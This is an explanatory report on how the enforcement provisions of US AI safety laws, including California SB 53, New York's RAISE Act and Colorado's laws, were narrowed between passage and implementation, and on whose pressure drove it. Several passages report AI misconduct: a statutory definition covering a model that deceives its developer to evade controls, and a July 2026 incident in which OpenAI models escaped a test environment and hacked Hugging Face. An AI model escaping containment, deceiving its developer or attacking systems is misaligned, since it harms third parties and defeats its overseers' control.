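# How enforcement provisions of AI safety laws are weakened between passage and implementation

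## How AI safety laws are enforced and when they can change

An AI safety law requires companies to assess, disclose or limit the dangers of the AI systems they build or use. In the United States, states have written most of these laws because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. California, New York and Illinois regulate companies that develop frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, which all three states define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Colorado and New York City regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, and Colorado's law also covers decisions about loans, housing and medical care. The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of system.

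The frontier laws bind very few companies. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models crossed the threshold in mid-2026, and analysts expected about 30 by 2027. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

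A legal duty has little effect unless someone can act when a company ignores it. A statute's enforcement provision determines who can act and how. Legislators, governors, agencies and judges can all change how that provision works, some of them long after the legislature has voted. Eight laws recur in the debate over such changes ("SB" stands for Senate Bill).

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Start date |
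|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, September 2024 | None |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Signed May 2024; repealed May 2026 | None: it never took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Signed May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
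| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | 1 January 2023; enforcement from 5 July 2023 |
| EU AI Act | In force | 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages to 2028 |

### The four parts of an enforcement provision

The most basic part of enforcement is who can bring a case. Under California's SB 53, the state can recover a fine only through a civil case brought by the attorney general (full text in *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, from AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). People injured by a frontier model cannot sue under the statute's safety rules because it gives them no private right of action. However, employees who work on safety risks can sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting a danger. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway.

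In New York, one office receives developers' reports and another sues. Under the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate), developers report to a new unit inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator. The unit must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who alone can seek the million-dollar fines. The unit itself can charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. New York has been late to hire staff for this work. The unit got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement team on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), about six weeks before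 the law's start date.

A law's trigger is the event or threshold that must occur before a duty to report or a penalty applies. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does, meets that definition only if it "results in death or bodily injury". One part of the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

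New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. That period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company gains no extra time by delaying its formal conclusion.

SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation and ties the amount to severity. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum fine is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty applies only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine of its own for failing to do so. The New York and Illinois laws make the same distinction.

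As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), let the attorney general seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, as well as financial penalties. A cure period weakens enforcement by giving a company time to fix a violation before the state can sue. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) requires the attorney general, until 2030, to give a company 60 days' notice and a chance to fix a violation before suing, wherever a fix is possible. A company that expects such a notice can reasonably assume it will face no penalty for a first violation if it fixes the problem in time.

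California leaves most compliance checks to the company and requires no outside review. The company publishes its own safety framework, describes in it how it uses outside assessors, and risks a fine if it breaks its own rules. Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither party may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that one chamber sent to the other also barred developers from tying the auditor's pay to the result.

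### The stages at which a law can change

Legislative committees do much of the early rewriting, often to win over opponents. These changes can come late, as they did with SB 53. An Assembly committee had approved a broader version 10–0. When the bill came back in September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), listed thirteen ways it had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", including the removal of a requirement for outside audits. The new text had gone into print only the week before, and the analysts warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

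On the floor, the whole chamber can change a bill. In a two-chamber legislature, both chambers can, and they must pass identical text. Colorado's SB 26-189 went from introduction to signing in thirteen days. The Senate adopted two floor amendments on 6 May 2026 and passed the bill the next day. The House passed a changed version on 9 May, the Senate accepted it 34–1 on 12 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May.

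A governor can sign or veto a bill. Colorado's governor has 30 days to decide at the end of a session, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). A veto often shapes the next bill. After California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he convened a working group on frontier AI, and legislators wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations.

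New York's governor can also change a bill through a chapter amendment, signing the bill on condition that the legislature soon passes a second one with agreed changes. The governor, the sponsor and the legislative leaders write these changes, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes as ranging from technical fixes to "significant dilutions". Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole RAISE Act with California's text or else veto it, then settled on a compromise with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. Her signing memo made her approval conditional on the deal, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

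New York's RAISE Act took nine months to go from passage to its final amended form. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the legislature passed the act in June 2025 and the governor signed it on 19 December. The amending bill was introduced on 6 January 2026, won final passage on 11 March, and was signed on 27 March. Legislators voted on the amendments, but their leaders had already settled the terms with the governor.

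A law's start date is set in the statute, so changing it normally takes another statute. Colorado legislators moved the start of SB 24-205 from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Drafters can also include a delay in the original law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law's registration and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027 and its safety framework and audit duties a year later.

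In rulemaking, an agency writes the detailed rules that determine how a statute works in practice. In Colorado, the attorney general writes the rules and will also enforce them. His department published a draft on 6 October 2026 that kept the start date of 1 January 2027. A cover letter told businesses that enforcement would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement is not binding. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, a written policy that gives businesses a chance to fix violations. The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly urged the department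 to make the rules stronger.

Crenshaw has a point about the cover letter, and people on the other side of the argument could make it too. If a promise of leniency is not binding, a later attorney general can drop it, but while it lasts it softens the law without any change to the statute's text. Rulemaking can also strengthen a law. New York's new unit may consider further reporting requirements, and Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reported.

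Courts can stop a state from enforcing a statute without changing its text. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of Colorado's SB 24-205 while a lawsuit went forward, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending challenge by the AI company xAI could also delay the replacement law. Congress can go further and displace state law altogether, which lawyers call pre-emption.

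To repeal a law, the legislature and governor must act again. Colorado repealed SB 24-205 weeks before its June start date, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The 2024 act had already faced a postponement and a court order, and it never applied to anyone.

### What counts as weakening

"Weakened" is a word that opponents and supporters of a change will fight over, so it needs a meaning that a reader can check against the texts. A change weakens an enforcement provision if it does at least one of these things to the version before it:

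- leaves fewer people able to act;
- raises the trigger, so that fewer events set off a report or a penalty;
- lowers the cost of a violation;
- reduces checking by outsiders;
- moves the start date later.

Calling a change "weakening" does not mean it is bad. For example, if a reporting threshold is so low that companies report every software fault, the reports that matter might get buried. Raising the threshold would then be an improvement, though it would still count as weakening.

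SB 53 is weaker than its earlier draft, which set a maximum fine ten times as high. The fine is still a gain over California law before 2026, when no statute dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models. People who disagree about SB 53 are often comparing it to different baselines.

The RAISE Act of June 2025 forbade developers to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the replacement text has no such ban. Removing this duty does not weaken enforcement in the sense above, because the attorney general can still sue. But it leaves her with less to enforce, which may matter more.

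A single amendment can also strengthen some parts of a law while weakening others. The amendment to the RAISE Act cut the maximum fines and delayed the start date, but it also created a permanent office that can write rules and is funded by large developers. It changed the law's trigger in both directions. The number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of a catastrophe fell from one hundred or more to more than fifty, which widens the law. But theft of a model's weights, previously reportable whenever it gave clear evidence of increased risk, became reportable only when somebody is hurt.

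## The view that late changes strip AI laws of their force

Some critics of California's AI policy helped to write it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that opponents had dismissed his warnings as science fiction. "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong," he said. He spoke after OpenAI's agents hacked another company in mid-2026 and state officials decided the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said California could have started work on mandatory audits if SB 1047 had become law. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, also called Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 a mistake, saying "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do".

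All three were talking about the veto. It is harder for them to object to amendments, because they accepted them. Wiener praised the final SB 53 as "very light touch", Encode backed it to the end, and Bores introduced the bill that amended his own act. Privacy groups and the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, have criticized late changes more broadly. They argue that the final laws mostly contain duties companies had already accepted, and that legislators removed the parts most likely to expose a violation under pressure from the industry.

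### Duties that companies had already accepted

SB 53's supporters made this point to win votes. Senator Scott Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, said the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" and creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. In July 2025 the sponsors told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, pointed out that most of the companies affected already published safety policies and reports on their models, though inconsistently. Most had also signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires similar documents.

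SB 53 also lets a large developer revise the safety framework it wrote for itself, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

This part of the argument has limits. A company can abandon a voluntary promise without legal penalty, and Transformer noted that some companies seemed to ignore theirs, but SB 53 makes breaking the published framework a violation punishable by a fine. The published policies could also help people who sue under other laws, because a court can use them to judge what counts as reasonable care in the industry.

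### Losing the means of catching a violation

Rules that a company writes for itself need an outside check. Transformer concluded that once the legislature dropped outside audits from SB 53, catching a company that broke its rules "would depend almost entirely on someone inside choosing to speak up". But the same round of amendments reduced the number of insiders who could safely speak up. The final text covers only employees in safety roles and leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees at AI companies, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

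The state can't easily check the paperwork either. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read companies' unredacted safety plans. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets if they give a reason, and the San Francisco Public Press found that the law gives the government no power to see the redacted material. The outlet concluded that the late edits turned the bill from an early warning system into "an exercise in post-disaster documentation".

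The Public Press overstates the weakness of the law's whistleblower protections. It reported that the law protects an employee who speaks up before anyone is hurt only if she accurately predicts a catastrophe, and it quoted Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, saying that such a person would need "a crystal ball". Under the bill's text, an employee is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's disclosure rules. The bar is still high, since a catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The outlet is more convincing when it compares the law with whistleblower laws in aviation, rail and car manufacturing, which cover contractors and any safety hazard.

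EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) similarly criticises Colorado's replacement law for removing companies' duty to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the requirements for risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and individuals cannot sue. He must now learn of violations without the reports that the 2024 act would have required. Companies must still tell people about automated decisions that affected them, so he may still learn of violations from complaints.

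### Pressure from the industry

David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who has helped draft state AI bills, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that lobbyists ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may" and at the last minute turn a well-meant text into "something that is meaningless".

The Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered their opposition to SB 1047. Roll Call (2024) reported that Google and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, opposed the bill. OpenAI, the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on it, according to Ghaffary (2024). Concessions did not win over the trade associations. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) accepted that supporters had amended the bill in good faith but objected that it still regulated the development of models instead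 of their misuse. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Vote "No" on SB 1047* (2024) said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it.

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, also wrote to Newsom on 15 August 2024. They called the risks behind the bill "hypothetical". A later letter published by the committee's Democrats names all eight signatories. After the veto, Lofgren praised Newsom and said the issue belonged with the federal government, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). She and Khanna told Mission Local in 2026 that they did not regret opposing the bill.

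The official record on SB 53 looks much more favorable. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) listed nearly fifty supporters and only eight opponents, all of them business associations. No frontier developer appears on either list, but CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* puts OpenAI among the opponents and Anthropic among the supporters. Wiener's spokesman said that Anthropic gave "technical assistance" and that the senator held discussions with TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. The Public Press reported that lobbying records show Anthropic spent $200,000 to influence the law it later endorsed.

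After failing to stop the RAISE Act in New York's legislature, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital (VC) firm Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied Governor Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The network spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in the state that year, Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and the trade group Tech:NYC both held fundraisers for Hochul, Dayen wrote in *The American Prospect*. Soon afterwards, Hochul proposed a draft amendment that would replace the whole act with California's text, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state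 senate, told the Public Press that during the negotiations "we felt a lot of pressure from the VC community".

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Technology investors also threatened the careers of legislators. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. The group released its first attack ad against Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, in the same week that Hochul sent her draft to legislators. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," an unnamed person who had read the draft told Lapowsky. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Bores warned such spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI.

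Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against Bores, while groups that favour AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, had spent $19 million for him (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). A group backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent another $10 million in support of Lasher (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*).

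Bores's loss is hard to call a victory for opponents of regulation. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Lasher had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Calvin told Axios that Bores had polled in single digits before the attacks and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his contest for a state senate seat the same day.

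But a campaign like this can frighten legislators without deciding the election. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". The threat of the campaign could have influenced the final RAISE amendments, though the primary's result could not have, because Hochul signed them three months before the vote.

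### Whether the pressure caused the cuts

The best evidence of cause comes from California, where the legislature's own analysts wrote that the September cuts to SB 53 were meant to answer opponents' concerns. They did not say which opponent wanted which cut, but in July 2025 the same committee had printed a letter from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The coalition objected to treating contractors as employees, to the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covered, and to a ban on false statements regardless of intent. The September text removed contractors from the whistleblower rules, took that power away from the attorney general, and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The legislature went further on contractors than the coalition had asked, since the coalition had suggested a separate category that would protect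 both employees and contractors.

The coalition's requests do not match the two most prominent cuts. Its letter commented on the 8 July text, which had no audit requirement and did not specify the size of the fine. The committee's amendments later added both, so the letter can't show who wanted them removed. The coalition also asked for the law to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and the legislature did the opposite by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

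The companies did not all want the same thing. Anthropic's own published proposal for transparency rules used a $100 million threshold, a fifth of the figure the legislature chose. Anthropic may have endorsed SB 53 because of the cuts, or because it had wanted most of the bill all along. Even safety advocates saw some merit in the companies' complaints. Sunny Gandhi of Encode told the Public Press that companies had pressed Wiener's team over whistleblowers, and that protecting too many people could expose trade secrets.

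Budgets explain some changes better than lobbying does. California's Department of Justice said it would need about $2 million a year and eight staff to handle SB 53, and that it could not absorb the cost. That plausibly explains why incident reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services instead. It is a poor explanation for dropping audits, which developers would have paid for, or for cutting the maximum fine, which saves the state nothing.

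Legal risk matters most in Colorado. xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, claiming that it violated the First Amendment and the guarantee of equal protection, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the case. The replacement law removed many of the disputed provisions. But well before the lawsuit, Governor Jared Polis had signed the original act with stated reservations and called a special session in 2025 partly to amend it. The lawsuit was also a form of industry pressure, since an AI company filed it.

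The New York evidence supports more than one reading. Hochul's spokesperson said that campaign donations have "no impact on government decisions", and Bores had raised about $250,000 for her. According to Lapowsky's sources, her draft went further than Tech:NYC had wanted, and the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. This suggests she was not simply adopting lobbyists' requests. She may have wanted a single standard for both states, but the industry wanted that too. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signed act as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". A wish for a common standard and a wish to satisfy the industry would have produced much the same text, so her motive can't be inferred from it.

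Drafting records could show whether lobbying produced the late changes. The most useful would be the versions of SB 53 exchanged between 29 August 2025, when it left the appropriations committee, and 5 September, with the name of whoever proposed each edit. The Public Press asked for records that would show who influenced the bill. Officials released letters sent to committees but withheld direct communication with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption, and Wiener's office declined to explain the edits. New York does not publish its negotiations over chapter amendments either. The critics' case would be much stronger if a company's draft contained the wording that later appeared in the law. A memo showing that Hochul's staff preferred California's text before the lobbying began would support the governor.

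California can be compared with Illinois without access to confidential files. The Illinois law applies to the same few companies but requires the yearly audits that California dropped. If lobbying disclosures showed that developers fought audits as hard in Illinois as in California, pressure alone could not explain why only California dropped them. If the companies barely objected in Illinois, the critics' account of California would be easier to believe.

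## The view that late changes make AI laws workable

Three Democratic governors objected in writing to AI bills their legislatures had passed. Jared Polis did so when he signed Colorado's SB 24-205 in May 2024, Gavin Newsom when he vetoed California's SB 1047 that September, and Kathy Hochul when she signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators change it. Trade associations and some policy researchers agree with much of what they wrote.

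Supporters of late changes argue that nobody can fairly enforce a vague duty, and that heavy penalties fall on companies that cannot yet know how to comply. They also argue that consistent rules across states lower costs without lowering safety, and that a narrow law is better than a vetoed bill because legislators can tighten the law later.

### Newsom's reasons and the working group

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) supported regulating AI but objected to the bill's scope. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". But the bill selected models by the cost and computing power of their training, so it would have put strict standards on trivial uses of a large model and none on a small, specialized model that might be just as dangerous. He thought this could give the public "a false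 sense of security". In *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), the trade group CCIA summarized his objection as the bill being "too broadly written and not appropriately risk based".

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, does not fix this. It still selects models by computing power, so it does not cover a small dangerous model. The two bills differ mostly in what companies must do and the penalties for failing to do it, and Newsom hardly discusses either in his veto message. A remark he made shortly before the veto, at a conference held by Salesforce, is a better guide to what followed. He said that SB 1047 would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence 'Safety' Bill*.

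After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom turned to a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had attacked the bill in an op-ed and whose startup had raised $230 million, Fortune (2024) reported. The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, set out principles for "evidence-based" legislation, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The group called its approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies design and disclose their own safety practices and outsiders check their claims. Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around the report, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

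*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the best defense of this design. It describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait leave people exposed to serious harm. A transparency law gets around this by producing the evidence a later law would need. The report's writers include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a leader of the working group who has since joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen, who now works at the state office that receives California's incident reports.

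They also list what California still has to do, including building up its capacity for outside assessment and making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Both belong to the "verify" half. So the working group's report supports a transparency law, but it does little to justify the cuts legislators made to SB 53 in September 2025, just before the final vote.

### Vague duties

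Hochul argued that the RAISE Act as passed was too vague. In her approval memo, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, she wrote that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her objection most obviously applied to the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The libertarian Reason Foundation objected in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* that the bill gave no examples, metrics or probability thresholds for the phrase, leaving the attorney general to decide what it meant.

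American courts routinely judge whether conduct was "reasonable" in negligence cases without a numerical threshold from the legislature. Defenders of the change can fairly reply that judges have more than a century of cases on road accidents and surgical errors to draw on, and nothing comparable for frontier models. A company might have learned what the phrase meant only by paying a $10 million fine.

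But Hochul and the legislators could have clarified the phrase instead of deleting the ban. Their amendment created an office that can write rules, and they could have told it to define "unreasonable risk". Lapowsky pointed out that Hochul's opening draft would have let a company release a model that had failed its own safety tests, and the final text has no ban either. The changes also did not address the Reason Foundation's worry about discretion, since a state agency now has more of it.

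Several other late changes also have little to do with vagueness. The New York changes came after passage, through the chapter amendment, and the California changes came before the final vote.

| Change | Stage | Is the duty clearer? | Who saves money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE: release ban removed | After passage | No, legislators dropped it without defining it | All large developers |
| RAISE: published safety frameworks must follow standard criteria | After passage | Yes | Nobody |
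| RAISE: theft of model weights reportable only once somebody is hurt | After passage | Yes | Developers with a theft to report |
| RAISE: maximum fines cut from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million | After passage | No | Violators |
| SB 53: attorney general can no longer redefine which developers the law covers | Before final vote | Yes | Developers near the threshold |
| SB 53: false statements allowed if reasonable and in good faith | Before final vote | No, a court must now judge good faith | Violators |
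| SB 53: outside audits removed | Before final vote | No | All large developers |

Three of the seven changes made a duty clearer. One of those three made the rule on stolen weights apply only after an injury. An injury is easier to establish than a raised risk, but a rule that applies only afterward comes too late to prevent that injury.

The narrower text was also unclear. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said that the event did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). In December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, wrote that it was still "unclear" whether any of the year's incidents had met the threshold, in her summary of a new bill, *The AI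 Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026).

### Penalties for companies that cannot yet know how to comply

The cost argument is strongest in Colorado, whose 2024 act reached ordinary businesses that use software to hire people or approve loans. Polis warned when he signed it that it would "create a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI". Adam Thierer, a commentator who opposes state AI laws, quotes this warning in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*. He also cites a forecast that the act would eliminate more than 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in output in the technology sector. Nobody can check the forecast, because the act never took effect. Still, a landlord or a small lender would plausibly have struggled with risk-management programs and impact assessments.

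The claim that these duties are too burdensome is harder to believe of frontier developers. The law firm Burgher Gray argued in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) that written protocols, annual reviews and five years of record-keeping would be out of proportion for early-stage companies. But according to a description quoted by the Reason Foundation, the act as passed applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train advanced models. Few early-stage companies have done that. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has backed the New York and Illinois laws. The Illinois law requires a yearly outside audit, so the largest developers evidently think they can afford such duties.

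Defenders of the cuts also tend to confuse the cost of obeying a law with the cost of breaking it. A lower fine saves money only for companies that break the rule, though it also reassures those that aren't sure whether they have. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the RAISE Act's original maximum fines were 2 percent of a year's revenue for a first violation and 6 percent for a later one, which is a lot to risk on a rule with no case law.

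Legislators can protect companies that make honest mistakes without protecting those that knowingly break the law. They can tie the fine to the severity of the violation, as SB 53 does, or give first-time violators a chance to fix the problem. Hochul's cut to the maximum fine applies to honest and reckless companies alike, so uncertainty about what the law requires can justify only part of it.

### Matching rules across states

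A company that trains one model for the whole country would like to follow one set of rules. Tech:NYC praised the signed RAISE Act for giving companies that work in several states a clearer idea of what to expect while Congress has not acted. With the amendments, two of the largest states would have "largely converged", according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the Illinois law shares nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms with the other two. OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for the strategy of having states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard.

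This is a good argument for shared definitions. If each state defined "frontier model" or "critical safety incident" differently, a company would need separate legal teams to work out whether it had anything to report, and regulators would struggle to compare the reports they received.

This argument is much weaker for matching deadlines, because a company can meet the strictest one. If it reports an incident to New York within 72 hours, it can send a report to California at the same time, well within California's 15-day limit. Berman and Oberfield report that industry pressed hard for a 15-day deadline in New York and lost. The two laws are still close enough that lawyers describe them as aligned.

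Matching California's law does not justify lower fines in New York. A higher maximum fine creates no paperwork for a company that is never fined, so New York could have kept its $10 million maximum alongside California's $1 million without adding compliance work.

A state that copies another state's law also adopts any cuts made to it. Hochul opened negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, which California had passed after what City & State New York (2025) called "significant changes at the behest of the wealthy and powerful AI developers". Legislators won back a few stronger terms, but they were working from a law California had already narrowed. If California's definition of an incident misses something important, the other two states' definitions probably miss it too, and all three legislatures would have to fix it.

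### Passing a narrow law and tightening it later

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey writes that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

Events in Colorado and California offer him some support. In Colorado, Polis signed a broad law that no company ever had to obey. In California, Newsom vetoed a broad bill and signed a narrow one sixteen months after Polis's signature. The narrow law took effect a year before Colorado's replacement law will. Narrow bills also found unexpected sponsors. By July 2025, Sarah Lightner, a Republican legislator in Michigan, had introduced an AI safety transparency bill, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

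The fact that a vetoed bill does nothing is a sound reason for Wiener or Bores to accept cuts they dislike. It doesn't explain why Newsom or Hochul should ask for those cuts, since governors decide whether to veto.

Illinois is the best evidence that standards rise once a first law is in place. Its legislators took the shared template and added the audits that had failed in both earlier states, along with whistleblower protections, which New York's act lacks, Davis Wright Tremaine notes. OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and then backed the stronger Illinois version. But Illinois wrote a new law rather than tightening one that had passed in narrow form, and because it passed audits, California may have given them up too early.

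By December 2026 neither California nor New York had strengthened its frontier law since settling its final text. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. California's law, SB 53, requires the state to revisit it every year, and the Hugging Face hack gave legislators a reason to strengthen it. OpenAI asked for a change on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its past support for the law "a little funny" but welcomed the request.

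The request came in the last days of the session, and legislators did not act on it in time. At an oversight hearing on 27 October, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package for the next session (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). Anthropic had written to Newsom that month, saying courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

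Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill, AB 1, on 7 December. It would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the summer's escapes and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour when lives are at imminent risk. State-assigned evaluators would work inside large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. The bill would also define a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, so a company that spends heavily but has little revenue would no longer avoid the heaviest duties. On the same day, state senators proposed emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

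This is roughly what defenders of narrow laws predicted, except for where the evidence came from. In Ziosi and colleagues' account, the law produces the evidence for the next law. Here much of the evidence came from companies that chose to disclose what had happened, as Bauer-Kahan points out, and SB 53 did not require them to. If OpenAI had kept quiet, legislators might have had much less to act on.

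AB 1 would also make California's rules differ from those of New York and Illinois, so its opponents can now use the argument for matching rules across states against the argument for tightening them later. The bill must still pass through the same committees and floor votes that narrowed SB 53. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign or veto it.

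## The view that enforcement should be national

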